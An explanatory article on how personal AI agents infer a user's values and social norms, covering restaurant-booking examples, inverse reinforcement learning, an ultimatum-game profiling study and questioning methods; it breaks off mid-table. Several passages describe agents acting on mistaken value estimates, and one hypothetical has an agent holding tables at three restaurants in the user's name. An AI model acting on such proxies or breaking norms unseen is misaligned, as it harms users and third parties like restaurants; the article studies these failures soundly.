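# Agents that learn a person's values and norms: ambiguous estimates, misaligned proxies and asking before acting

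## What must an agent know to act for a person?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person, such as by booking a table, buying a ticket or writing a message. People's requests leave out much of what they want, so the agent has to fill the gaps by estimating what the person values and which social norms, or shared rules of conduct, the person follows. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists study how to form such estimates, how far evidence can settle them, and what an agent should do when the evidence is not enough.

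Consumers can now use personal agents. Meta launched Muse, which can research purchases and reserve restaurant tables, in Britain on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces UK consumer law, said the same day that this law covers personal agents and that similar products will probably follow within months.

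### One request

The request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents. It doesn't specify the restaurant, the time or the number of people. The agent can infer the restaurant from past reservations, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The time and the party size depend on tomorrow's occasion. Ning and colleagues hold that no history can supply these details, and that the agent must ask the user for them with a clarifying question.

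Whether an agent should infer a detail or ask about it is clearer in the test than on a real phone. Human reviewers checked every missing detail, and where the invented user's history gave weak or mixed evidence, they rewrote it to show a clear preference. A real person's records are not edited this way. If someone booked for two at half past seven on eight of the last ten occasions, the agent can make a decent guess about tomorrow, but it could be wrong. Habits also change. In one kind of test case, a traveller has mostly chosen window seats but has switched to aisle seats in recent months, so the agent would be wrong to copy the most frequent choice.

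The request also leaves out what the restaurant expects. Restaurants match tables to staff and opening hours, and they lose money when customers cancel or fail to turn up. Business Quarter explains that operators therefore need to know whether an agent can pass on booking conditions accurately and handle changes and cancellations. For diners, these concerns become norms, such as arriving with roughly the number they booked for, cancelling early enough for the restaurant to fill the table, and tipping where that is customary. An agent can break these norms in the user's name without the user knowing, for instance by holding tables at three restaurants while the user decides. One safeguard is confirmation, in which the person approves a specific action before the agent takes it. Here, the user would approve the specific table, time and cancellation fee.

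### Values, preferences, instructions and norms

A value is something a person finds important across many situations, such as fairness or wealth. A preference ranks particular options, such as a bistro above a steakhouse. An instruction is what the person tells the agent to do. The three can conflict. A user who values thrift, and usually prefers the bistro for that reason, may still tell the agent to book the steakhouse for a birthday. The agent should book it, but should not conclude that the user has stopped caring about money. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that researchers often use values, goals and preferences interchangeably for what an agent should match. The paper treats values as the most abstract of these, goals as the form values take in a given context, and preferences as priorities among options that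 rest on both.

People's values are fairly stable, but how people rank them changes with the situation. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the two during a pandemic. An agent that has estimated a person's ranking from weeknight dinners may therefore choose badly for an anniversary dinner.

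A social norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group follow and expect of each other in a given situation. Norms "mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), and they need not be written down. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a more exact account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm on the condition that they believe others will follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Tipping fits this account, since a diner who tips at home may stop in a country where nobody tips or expects a tip. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is just as widespread, but it is not a norm in this sense because people would do it whatever they expected of others. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell which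 of the two was a norm.

Norms and values can conflict within one person. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, give the example of someone who copies colleagues in working overtime although this goes against their own values. Now give that person a personal agent with access to the calendar. The agent sees one late evening at the office after another. If it takes them as a sign of what the person finds important, it will accept a seven o'clock meeting and move the dinner, which is the reverse of what the person would want if the office had no such custom. (Whether the person would thank the agent for refusing the meeting is a harder matter, since breaking the norm has a price too.)

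### What researchers mean by value alignment

The wider aim of getting an AI system to act in line with people's values is usually called value alignment. McKinlay and colleagues analysed 172 papers from a search that ran to November 2023, and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some authors mean that the agent's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximise, should agree with the person's. Others state a broad goal and say little about how to reach it. Still others ask whether the norms that govern a system fit the values of the people in it. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that has to put abstract values into practice in many contexts, within the cognitive limits of both sides, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

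If alignment means matching objective functions, the agent has finished learning once its function matches the user's. But if alignment is a process, the agent has to keep learning even after they match, because circumstances change and the user's values can change with them.

The review also distinguishes technical alignment, which is getting a system to follow given values, from normative alignment, which is deciding which values those should be. Serving a single user simplifies the second problem but does not remove it. The restaurant also has a stake in the booking, and even with the user alone, someone must decide whether the agent should follow the user's instructions or their implicit needs, a question the review takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. For example, a user who says "cancel it" an hour before dinner may not know that cancelling now costs £20 a head.

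### From choices to an estimate

Liscio and colleagues divide inferring values into steps. The two that matter most for a single user are identifying which values are relevant to the situation and estimating how the person ranks them. When asked directly about their values, people tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match their actual behaviour, but behaviour often leaves the values behind it implicit. Liscio and colleagues propose using people's actions together with the reasons they give for them. The simplest case, however, is an agent that has only past choices to learn from.

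An agent acting for a person needs a way to represent what that person might want. This is usually a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. For example, a reward function might subtract a point for every pound a meal costs, so that a £20 dinner scores −20 and a £35 dinner scores −35. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If someone repeatedly chooses cheap dinners, it might infer a function that penalises price.

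Suppose the user's usual restaurant costs £20 a head and is 10 minutes from home, and that on each past evening the only alternative was a grander place at £35 a head, 25 minutes away. The agent considers three estimates of what the user wants: cheap meals, short trips or fine dining. It also needs a model of how wants lead to choices. Suppose it assumes that, nine times out of ten, people pick the option they prefer.

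The agent can then apply Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It starts with a probability for each estimate, multiplies it by how probable that estimate made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(R_i \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_j P(c \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)}$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the candidate reward functions and $c$ is the choice. A person who wants cheap meals or short trips books the usual restaurant with probability 0.9, and a person who wants fine dining books it with probability 0.1. If the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these three candidates, the bookings change them as follows.

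| What the user wants | Before any booking | After one booking | After ten bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap meals | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.625 |
| Short trips | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| Fine dining | 0.20 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

The bookings almost rule out fine dining, but they don't separate cheap meals from short trips, because both made every booking equally probable. The odds between those two were five to three before the first dinner and are still five to three after the tenth, and a hundred more dinners of the same kind wouldn't change them. This is ambiguity, which means that two or more estimates of a person's values and norms fit the evidence equally well. In technical terms, the user's reward function is not identifiable from these choices, because no amount of this kind of evidence can determine it uniquely. A different kind of evidence might, since a single booking on an evening when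 the cheap restaurant was far away and the near one was expensive would shift the odds.

The evidence against fine dining is also weaker than it appears in the table, because it depends on the nine-times-out-of-ten model. Suppose the user loves grand restaurants but eats with a partner who can't stand them and usually gets their way. The correct model would then give a booking at the usual restaurant a probability of about 0.9 under all three estimates, because the partner steers the pair there even if the user wants fine dining. The same ten bookings would leave the probability of fine dining at about 0.2, where it started. The bookings can't establish which model is right, so the agent or its designer has to add a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what a person wants, or how rationally they pursue it, that behaviour alone cannot establish. Liscio and colleagues report this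 as a standing criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which cannot estimate a person's rationality and their value preferences at the same time.

### When several estimates fit

This matters little while the usual restaurant has a free table, because the agent should book it whether the user wants cheap meals or short trips. Suppose it is full tomorrow and two other places have room. One costs £18 a head and is 40 minutes away, and the other costs £45 a head and is five minutes away. The agent should book the first if the user wants cheap meals and the second if the user wants short trips.

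An agent that acts on the more probable estimate will book the distant table. That estimate is then a proxy, meaning the values or reward function an agent acts on in place of the person's true ones. If the user actually cares about short trips and loses a point for each minute of travel, the distant table scores −40 and the near one would have scored −5. The 35-point difference is the agent's regret, which is how much worse its action is than the best available one, measured by the person's true values. The agent can't calculate its regret without knowing those true values.

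The starting probabilities, 0.5 against 0.3, determined the booking. A designer may have picked them, or they may reflect what other customers tend to want, but they did not come from anything this user did.

An agent need not commit to a single estimate. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that holds a pool of possible utility functions (reward functions, in the terms used here). As summarised on the online forum LessWrong, the agent weights each function by its probability given the history of interaction, then chooses the action with the highest expected value over the pool. This is an improvement, because an estimate with a probability of 0.375 still counts towards the decision. But the agent must still book one of the two tables or ask the user, and the weights are still in the original ratio of five to three. The calculation also requires a rate of exchange between pounds and minutes,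 which the agent cannot learn from ten evenings on which the cheaper restaurant was also the nearer one.

Considering norms adds to the estimates that fit the ten bookings. Perhaps the user cares little about price or distance and goes to the usual restaurant because the whole team goes there on Fridays. That explains the bookings as well as anything in the table, but gives no reason to choose either of the free tables. The sensible step would be to find out where the team is going instead.

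Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that ignoring such ambiguity "might lead to great regret and unethical actions". They measured how much ambiguity remains in a simulated bargaining game over a fixed sum of money, which is about the simplest setting that contains both values and norms.

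## Can an agent recover a person's values in a simple bargaining game?

The bargaining game is the ultimatum game, which economists introduced in 1982 and still use to study how people divide money. One player, the proposer, demands part of a fixed sum and offers the rest to the other player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing.

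Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of offers. By contrast, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would demand almost everything. An offer of 40% has at least two explanations. The proposer may think a roughly even split is fair, or may want as much money as possible and demand no more than responders usually accept. An agent bargaining for the proposer would need to know which motive the proposer has, because the two lead to different demands when the responder's expectations change.

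Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether an agent could estimate a proposer's values, and the weight the proposer gave to norms, from the proposer's behaviour. No people took part. A simulated person made the demands, and a program called the profiling agent observed them and made the estimates. Each experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who played 20 rounds over a sum of 1,000 units, with a different anonymous partner each round. The profiling agent had a large advantage because the researchers wrote the simulated person's decision rule and built the same rule into the agent. Any ambiguity that remains therefore can't come from the agent using the wrong decision rule.

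### How the simulated person decides

In each round the simulated proposer works out what its values recommend and what the norm recommends, then takes a weighted average of the two:

$$d = wV + (1-w)N$$

Here $d$ is the demand, $V$ is the value demand, $N$ is the norm demand, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A person with $w = 1$ ignores the norm, and a person with $w = 0$ follows it exactly.

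The value demand depends on two values, wealth and fairness. The model comes from Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, who assumed that the more a person cares about one of these, the less they care about the other. A single number, written here as $\delta$, is therefore enough to describe the person's values. It is the importance of wealth minus the importance of fairness. Wealth has importance $1 + 0.5\delta$ and fairness has importance $1 - 0.5\delta$. The person scores each possible demand as follows and picks the whole number with the highest score:

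$$u(d) = -\frac{1 + 0.5\delta}{s_w + 0.5} - \frac{1 - 0.5\delta}{s_f + 0.5}$$

$$s_w = \frac{d}{1000}, \qquad s_f = 1 - \frac{|500 - d|}{500}$$

The terms $s_w$ and $s_f$ measure how far a demand satisfies wealth and fairness. Wealth satisfaction rises steadily with the demand. Fairness satisfaction is 1 at an even split and falls to 0 when one player takes everything. Because satisfaction is in the denominator, the penalty for neglecting a value grows faster the more it is neglected, so most people compromise. Someone who cares equally about wealth and fairness ($\delta = 0$) has a value demand of about 525. At $\delta = 0.5$ it is 631, and at $\delta = 1$ it is 743.

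The formula printed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues omits the "1 −" that Mercuur and colleagues include in the fairness term. Without it, the formula rewards unequal splits, and everyone who gives both values some importance would demand the full 1,000. If the "1 −" is restored, the value demand stays at 500 for any $\delta$ below about −0.12, then rises to 1,000 at about 1.79. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also give 1.79 as their upper limit, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the simulation.

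Proposers never see what other proposers demand, so they have to infer what responders expect from their replies. The norm demand is the average of the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted. If those are 640 and 560, the norm demand is 600. If responders have only rejected demands, the proposer averages the lowest rejected demand with 500, and if they have only accepted demands, the highest accepted demand with 1,000. Before any reply, the proposer draws a number at random from a distribution that matches human demands.

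This is a thin notion of a norm. A proposer who cared only about money would also ask for less after a rejection, to avoid getting nothing, and the model would count that caution as respect for a norm.

Responders similarly set a threshold that blends their values with the average of the demands they have seen, and they reject any demand above it.

### Fitting the simulation to people

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adjusted the population of simulated people until its behaviour resembled a set of 5,950 human demands and replies. Mercuur's group had assembled these data from experiments that Cooper and Dutcher (2011) analysed in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*. The fit is good in the first round, where people demand 561.8 on average and the simulated players 557.9. By the tenth round people demand 584.2 and the simulated players 646.8, so the simulated players raise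 their demands much more with experience than people do. The rule for proposers whose demands have all been accepted may be part of the reason. If a proposer's first demand is 520 and it is accepted, they infer a norm of 760, far above the only demand they have made.

The published settings for this population probably contain another mistake, a swap of the labels $w$ and $\delta$. They give $w$ an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, and $\delta$ an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. But $w$ can't be negative, and the researchers searched for its average only between 0 and 1. Mercuur and colleagues had also found a best fit for $\delta$ of −0.55 with a standard deviation of 1.14, nearly the same as the numbers printed for $w$. Swapping the labels makes value demands vary across people by about 110 units, close to the 109.2 that the later study reports. With the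 labels as printed, they would vary by only about half as much.

The swap affects what the agent can learn. If $\delta$ averages −0.6, about two thirds of the simulated people have a $\delta$ below −0.12, where the value demand is always exactly 500. In that range, someone who cares slightly more about fairness than wealth behaves just like someone who cares almost only about fairness, so the agent could not tell them apart however long it played this game.

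### Three people who make the same demand

To estimate a person's $\delta$ and $w$, the profiling agent tries every combination of 101 values of $w$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 192 values of $\delta$, which makes 19,392 candidates. The printed lower limit for $\delta$ is −0.15, but the number of candidates and the corrected formula both imply −0.12. For each candidate, the agent calculates what such a person would have demanded in the rounds it has watched. It keeps the candidate with the smallest average error, or all of them if several tie, which the study calls ambiguity.

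Suppose the norm demand is 600 and the person demands 650. The agent can explain this in many ways, including the three below.

| Value demand | Weight on values, $w$ | Demand if the norm is 600 | Demand if the norm is 500 | Demand if the norm is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 1 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 650 | 600 | 700 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 650 | 575 | 725 |

The person with a value demand of 650 mildly favours wealth ($\delta$ of about 0.59) and ignores the norm. The person with a value demand of 800 favours wealth much more strongly ($\delta$ of about 1.23) and asks for less only because of the norm. When the norm is 600, both demand 650, so they are indistinguishable. If the norm falls to 500, their demands differ by 75.

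The three pairs come from a continuous range. Rearranging the decision rule gives the value demand that each weight would require:

$$V = N + \frac{d - N}{w}$$

With a norm of 600 and a demand of 650, this becomes $V = 600 + 50/w$. Every weight from 0.125 to 1 gives a value demand the model allows. On the agent's grid, where demands are rounded to whole numbers, several dozen candidates fit.

As with the repeated restaurant bookings, a second demand of 650 at the same norm rules nothing out. A demand at a different norm produces a new equation. Subtracting one from the other removes the value demand and leaves the weight:

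$$w = 1 - \frac{d_1 - d_2}{N_1 - N_2}$$

If the person demands 650 at a norm of 600 and 600 at a norm of 500, then $w = 1 - 50/100 = 0.5$, and the value demand must be 700. In principle, two rounds are enough to find both, but if the two norms are equal, the fraction becomes 0/0 and the weight could be anything.

Varied norms can't help an agent learn the values of a person who gives them zero weight. The value demand drops out of the decision rule, so the person always demands what the norm recommends and all 192 values of $\delta$ fit equally well. A weight just above zero is nearly as bad. At $w = 0.02$, people with value demands of 600 and 620 differ in their actual demands by 0.4 of a unit, which rounding usually hides. Someone who always follows the norm may have strong values, but an agent can't learn them only by watching that person play this game.

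### What the agent learns by watching

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran the game 100 times. When the agent had watched between one and four rounds, an average of 69.2 candidate estimates explained the person's demands equally well. With more rounds, the share of cases with a unique best estimate rose at first, then levelled off at about 60%.

The estimates still predicted the observed demands almost perfectly. After ten rounds, the typical error was 0.082 units on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although only 57.4% of the estimates were unique. An agent can therefore predict a person's behaviour very accurately without knowing the reasons for it. The fit was also very close with fewer than four rounds, but the researchers note that most of those estimates would fail once the person had seen different replies.

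Some ambiguity remains after 20 rounds, probably in part because the norm stops changing. It changes only when a responder rejects a lower demand than before or accepts a higher one. Suppose a person has a value demand of 500 and a weight of 0.8, and responders accept every demand. After a first demand of 520, the norm goes to 760, then 776, then 778. The person's next demands are 552, 555 and 556, and every round from the fifth on repeats the one before.

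Rounding demands to whole numbers adds to the problem. The norm had a standard deviation of only 36.1 units across ten rounds. If two norms are 36 units apart, changing the weight by 0.01 changes the gap between the two demands by 0.36 of a unit, which rounding may hide. Neighbouring points on the grid can therefore tie.

That makes the 60% less alarming. After ten rounds, the candidates that still fitted had an average standard deviation of 0.021 in $\delta$ and 0.008 in $w$. For a typical person, 0.021 in $\delta$ corresponds to about five units of value demand. Most of the remaining ambiguity is between candidates that are almost the same, and an agent could pick any of them without doing much harm. But an average can hide a few people with very wide ranges of candidates, and the model implies that people who care little about their own values, relative to the norm, will be among them.

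A unique estimate can still be wrong. The researchers counted how many candidates fitted and measured how well they predicted demands. They did not report how far the estimates were from the simulated people's true values, although these are known in a simulation.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that the competing estimates may give an agent "undesired properties" when it acts on the person's behalf. The three-person table provides an example. Suppose the agent settles on a value demand of 800 and a weight of 0.25, but the person's actual figures are 650 and 1. At a norm of 600, the mistake doesn't show because the agent and the person would both demand 650. If the agent then bargains with a group whose norm is 700, it demands 725. This leaves the responder with 275 instead of 350, which the person would consider too little. If the responder refuses, the person gets nothing. In a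 group with a norm of 500, the same agent demands 575, and the person loses 75 units because the agent gives weight to a norm they don't care about.

### Two ways of asking

When several estimates tie, the profiling agent can question the person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues designed two methods for this, both meant to change the norm and see how the person's demand responds. The questioning takes place in a side game, so the answers don't affect how the person plays afterwards.

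One way to narrow the candidates is to keep playing. The agent takes the responder's role and, in effect, asks what the person's next demand would be. It rejects the demand if it is lower than any rejected so far, and accepts it if it is higher than any accepted so far. Either reply moves the norm. The agent then searches again with the new evidence, and repeats the process until one candidate is left or it reaches a limit on interactions.

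The other method uses counterfactual questions. The agent asks what the person would demand next if their opponent had given the opposite reply to a past proposal, accepting it instead of rejecting it or vice versa. For each earlier round, it works out what the norm would have been with the reply reversed, then asks about the round that would take the norm furthest from those it has already seen.

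A counterfactual question can distinguish between possible values better than further play. Suppose a person first demands 700 and the opponent rejects it. The norm is now the average of 700 and 500, which is 600, and the person demands 650. Someone with a value demand of 700 and a weight of 0.5 would demand this, as would someone with a value demand of 800 and a weight of 0.25. If play continues and the agent rejects the 650, the norm falls to 575 and the two people would next demand 637.5 and 631.25, a difference of 6.25. If the agent instead asks what the person would demand had the opponent accepted the original 700, the norm becomes 850 and the two people would demand 775 and 837.5, a difference of 62.5.

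The results after ten observed rounds show the same difference in efficiency.

| | Unique estimates | Average number of further interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 57.4% | none |
| Further play | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

Further play yields a unique estimate slightly more often than the counterfactuals do, by about three percentage points, but it takes more than four times as many interactions. Eight rounds of practice bargaining is a lot to ask of someone who wanted an agent to save them time, so the counterfactuals look like the better choice for most purposes.

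The researchers also report averages across different lengths of observation, but the wording is misleading. They write that further play produced a unique estimate in 33.2% of the ambiguous cases and counterfactuals in 27.2%. After ten rounds, 42.6% of the estimates were ambiguous. Resolving a third of those would have raised the share of unique estimates to about 72%, yet it rose to 86.7% with further play. The figures make more sense as percentage points added to that share, since the gains at ten rounds are 29.3 points for further play and 26.1 for counterfactuals. On this reading, further play resolved about 69% of the cases that were ambiguous at ten rounds, and counterfactuals about 61%. The averages per interaction, 4.1 for further play and 16.5 for counterfactuals, are then percentage points too.

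Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also let the agent set the norm directly. When it could choose any norm from 0 to 1,000 and had up to 20 interactions, 97% of the estimates were unique. This supports the argument from the equations, because the agent had a wider range of norms but no new kind of evidence. Some of the remaining 3% may be estimates for people with weights at or near zero. When norms were restricted to the more realistic range of 500 to 1,000, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the results were close to those of the two questioning methods. An agent outside a simulation would have even less freedom, since it can't decide what a person's social circle expects of them.

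### Would it work with real people?

No published follow-up appears to have tested these two questioning methods on human proposers. The simulated person answers a counterfactual question by putting a new number into a formula, but a human would have to remember a particular round, imagine a different reply, and work out what would have seemed normal at that point. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this could be very demanding, and suggest that playing more rounds may suit people better because it relies on what they have just experienced.

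Hypothetical questions might also change people's answers. In a related technique, the strategy method, players say in advance how they would respond to each possible move by the other player. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, used it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. People made more selfish choices under the strategy method than expected from their beliefs about the other player. The technique also changed which norm they had in mind, from "give half" to "match others' behaviour". If an agent's hypothetical questions have a similar effect, the agent will be measuring a norm that its questions introduced.

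More recent evidence is more reassuring. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment with over 8,000 people that included a small ultimatum game. Answering for every possible offer did not appear to change responders' tendency to reject unfair ones. It did make them less likely to reject fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. If so, hypothetical questions might show people's preferences more clearly than ordinary play does. But in both experiments, people said how they would react to others' moves. No proposer had to imagine a different past, so the results are only indirect evidence about the profiling agent's counterfactuals.

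A larger difficulty is that the agent already knows the person's decision rule. It knows that only wealth and fairness matter, that there is one norm, that the person averages the two demands, and that their values never change. Mercuur and colleagues used a different rule, in which some people always follow their values and others always follow the norm. In the first round, a population that used values alone matched the human averages as well as a mixed one did. Over several rounds, no mixture fully reproduced what people did. The human data therefore do not settle which rule people use, and an agent with the wrong rule could arrive at a unique but mistaken estimate.

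The rule also leaves out some motives. Cooper and Dutcher found that responders become more likely to accept high offers and reject low ones as they gain experience. Responders are also less likely to accept a given offer when the previous one was larger. The simulated responders would do this too, because a generous offer lowers the average demand they have seen, which lowers their threshold. But Cooper and Dutcher conclude that reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind treatment, fits the human data best. If proposers also have this wish, the profiling agent cannot represent it and would have to treat a grudge as a norm or as a love of money.

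In later work, the Delft group dropped the bargaining game and studied the reasons people give for their choices. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) used a survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as leaving the matter to the market or having residents organise it themselves, and could explain their choices in writing. The researchers tried to estimate how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, protecting nature and self-determination.

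Estimating values from choices alone worked badly here, for a reason we would expect from the bargaining game. The method used a table of which values each policy served, and gave each value the points a person had assigned to the policies that served it. Cost-effectiveness was listed under all six policies, so it received all 100 points from everyone and always ranked first or joint first, no matter what the person chose.

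*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended this work. Its combined method used both a person's choices and their written reasons, and gave priority to the reasons when the two pointed to different values. Two human evaluators read the choices and reasons of a sample of participants and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. A method that used only the written reasons did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the reasons.

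The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The evaluators agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both judged. They also worked from the same written reasons as the method, so a method favouring those reasons was likely to come closer to their view. The evaluators and the method may have misjudged the participants in the same way.

Liscio and colleagues then tested a strategy for choosing whom an agent should question. It picked the people whose choices conflicted most with their stated reasons, and checked whether a language model had correctly identified the values in what they wrote. It performed no better than picking people at random. One cause may be that people who had written very little showed the largest conflicts, so the strategy kept selecting those with the least text to learn from. The researchers again simulated the questioning, using labels that annotators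 had already attached to the survey. The 2022 paper sketches how a real exchange might go, with the agent saying, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" No one asked the participants in Súdwest-Fryslân such a question, though Liscio and colleagues write that consulting them would be the most effective way to check the estimates.

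## Why can the same behaviour fit different values?

The profiling agent in the bargaining game knew the simulated person's decision rule and still often found several estimates that fitted equally well. An agent observing a real person knows less, and how much it can learn depends on what it assumes about the person. It helps to start with the most favourable assumption, that the person always chooses rationally, and then drop it.

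### Different wants, same choices

Researchers usually describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function gives a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each move from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the moves earn $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on, their total value is

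$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

A rational person acts to maximise their expected total reward. Their policy describes what they would do in every state. We can generously assume that the agent knows the whole policy.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Songhwai Oh derives their test for rewards that depend only on the current state. A reward passes if, in every state, no other action leads on average to next states of higher value than the policy's action does. A reward of zero everywhere always passes because it gives every state a value of zero, so the test can never rule out that the person wants nothing.

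Ng and Russell proposed choosing the candidate reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This excludes the zero reward, but applying the rule teaches the agent nothing new about the person.

Scaling is the simplest change that leaves behaviour alone. If a £20 dinner scores −40 instead of −20 and a £35 dinner −70 instead of −35, the person still books the cheaper one. The same is nearly true of people who make mistakes. Many methods assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but never certain:

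$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ and choosing optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. The nine-times-out-of-ten rule in the restaurant example follows this model, with $\beta$ times the difference in $Q$ equal to about 2.2. Someone who cares twice as much but chooses half as consistently behaves in exactly the same way. This ambiguity does no harm while the agent serves one person, but it would matter for a couple who share an agent, because the agent would have to compare how strongly each of them cares.

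### Moving reward around: the gym on the way home

Another change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. Give each state any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each move:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, suppose a user leaves work each evening and either goes straight home or stops at the gym first. The discount factor is 0.9. A reluctant exerciser dislikes the gym but feels good on the way home afterwards. If we set the potential of the gym to 10 and that of work and home to 0, the rewards become those of a keen exerciser, who enjoys the gym and hates leaving it.

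| | Reluctant exerciser, $R$ | Keen exerciser, $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Work to gym | −2 | 7 |
| Gym to home | 5 | −5 |
| Work straight to home | 2 | 2 |
| Total via the gym, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total via the gym, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 4.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, both people go to the gym, because 2.5 is more than 2. If they were Boltzmann-rational, they would also skip it equally often, because their totals are identical. An agent that can't tell them apart doesn't know whether the user enjoys exercise or puts up with it for its benefits.

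The trick works because the added terms cancel along any route:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route from that state. The cancellation doesn't depend on how probable each route is, so if a new bus sometimes broke down and took the user somewhere else, the two exercisers would still agree about whether to catch it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from scaling, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

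The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the user becomes more impatient and $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, the reluctant exerciser goes straight home, while the keen one still goes to the gym. The same error occurs if a designer learns the rewards at one discount factor and lets the agent plan with another.

This three-state example is adapted from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which proves that even a tiny change in the discount factor can produce such a reversal. But the proof relies on allowing rewards of any size. For the two estimates to disagree when the discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the potential of the gym would have to be below −45. With a potential of −100, the trip to the gym scores −92 and the trip home 105. If we rule out rewards larger than 10 in either direction, no shaping of the reluctant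 exerciser's rewards reverses the choice at 0.89. An agent with sensible limits on the rewards it estimates is therefore safer than the theorem might suggest, at least when the options aren't close to a tie.

### Outcomes the person doesn't control

Suppose the user often goes to a restaurant where the staff seat half the guests by the window and half by the kitchen. One estimate gives a window table 10 points and a kitchen table 0, and another does the reverse. Under both estimates the restaurant is worth 5 points on average, so both explain why the user prefers it to one worth 4. Then the restaurant starts letting guests choose their table. If the user actually prefers the window, an agent with the second estimate picks the kitchen table, for a regret of 10 points.

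Skalse and Abate call this kind of change redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. Their example is a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes the walker right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A walker who earns 1 point for each of these outcomes behaves like one who earns −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, since both average 1. If leftward moves earn the same numbers with the signs reversed, then on dry ground, where the walkers move straight, the first wants to go right and the second left.

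Redistribution also permits any change to the reward for an outcome with probability zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a closely related result for very general sets of states and actions. It shows that, for a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward function only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that never occur under the person's policy. This gap in the evidence is a problem for a personal agent, because much of its use lies in doing things the user has never done.

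### Which differences matter later

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Whether a difference is harmless depends on the environment in which the agent uses its estimate. In the table, a new environment has the same states and actions but different probabilities of moving between states.

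| Change to the reward function | Same environment and discount | New environment | New discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
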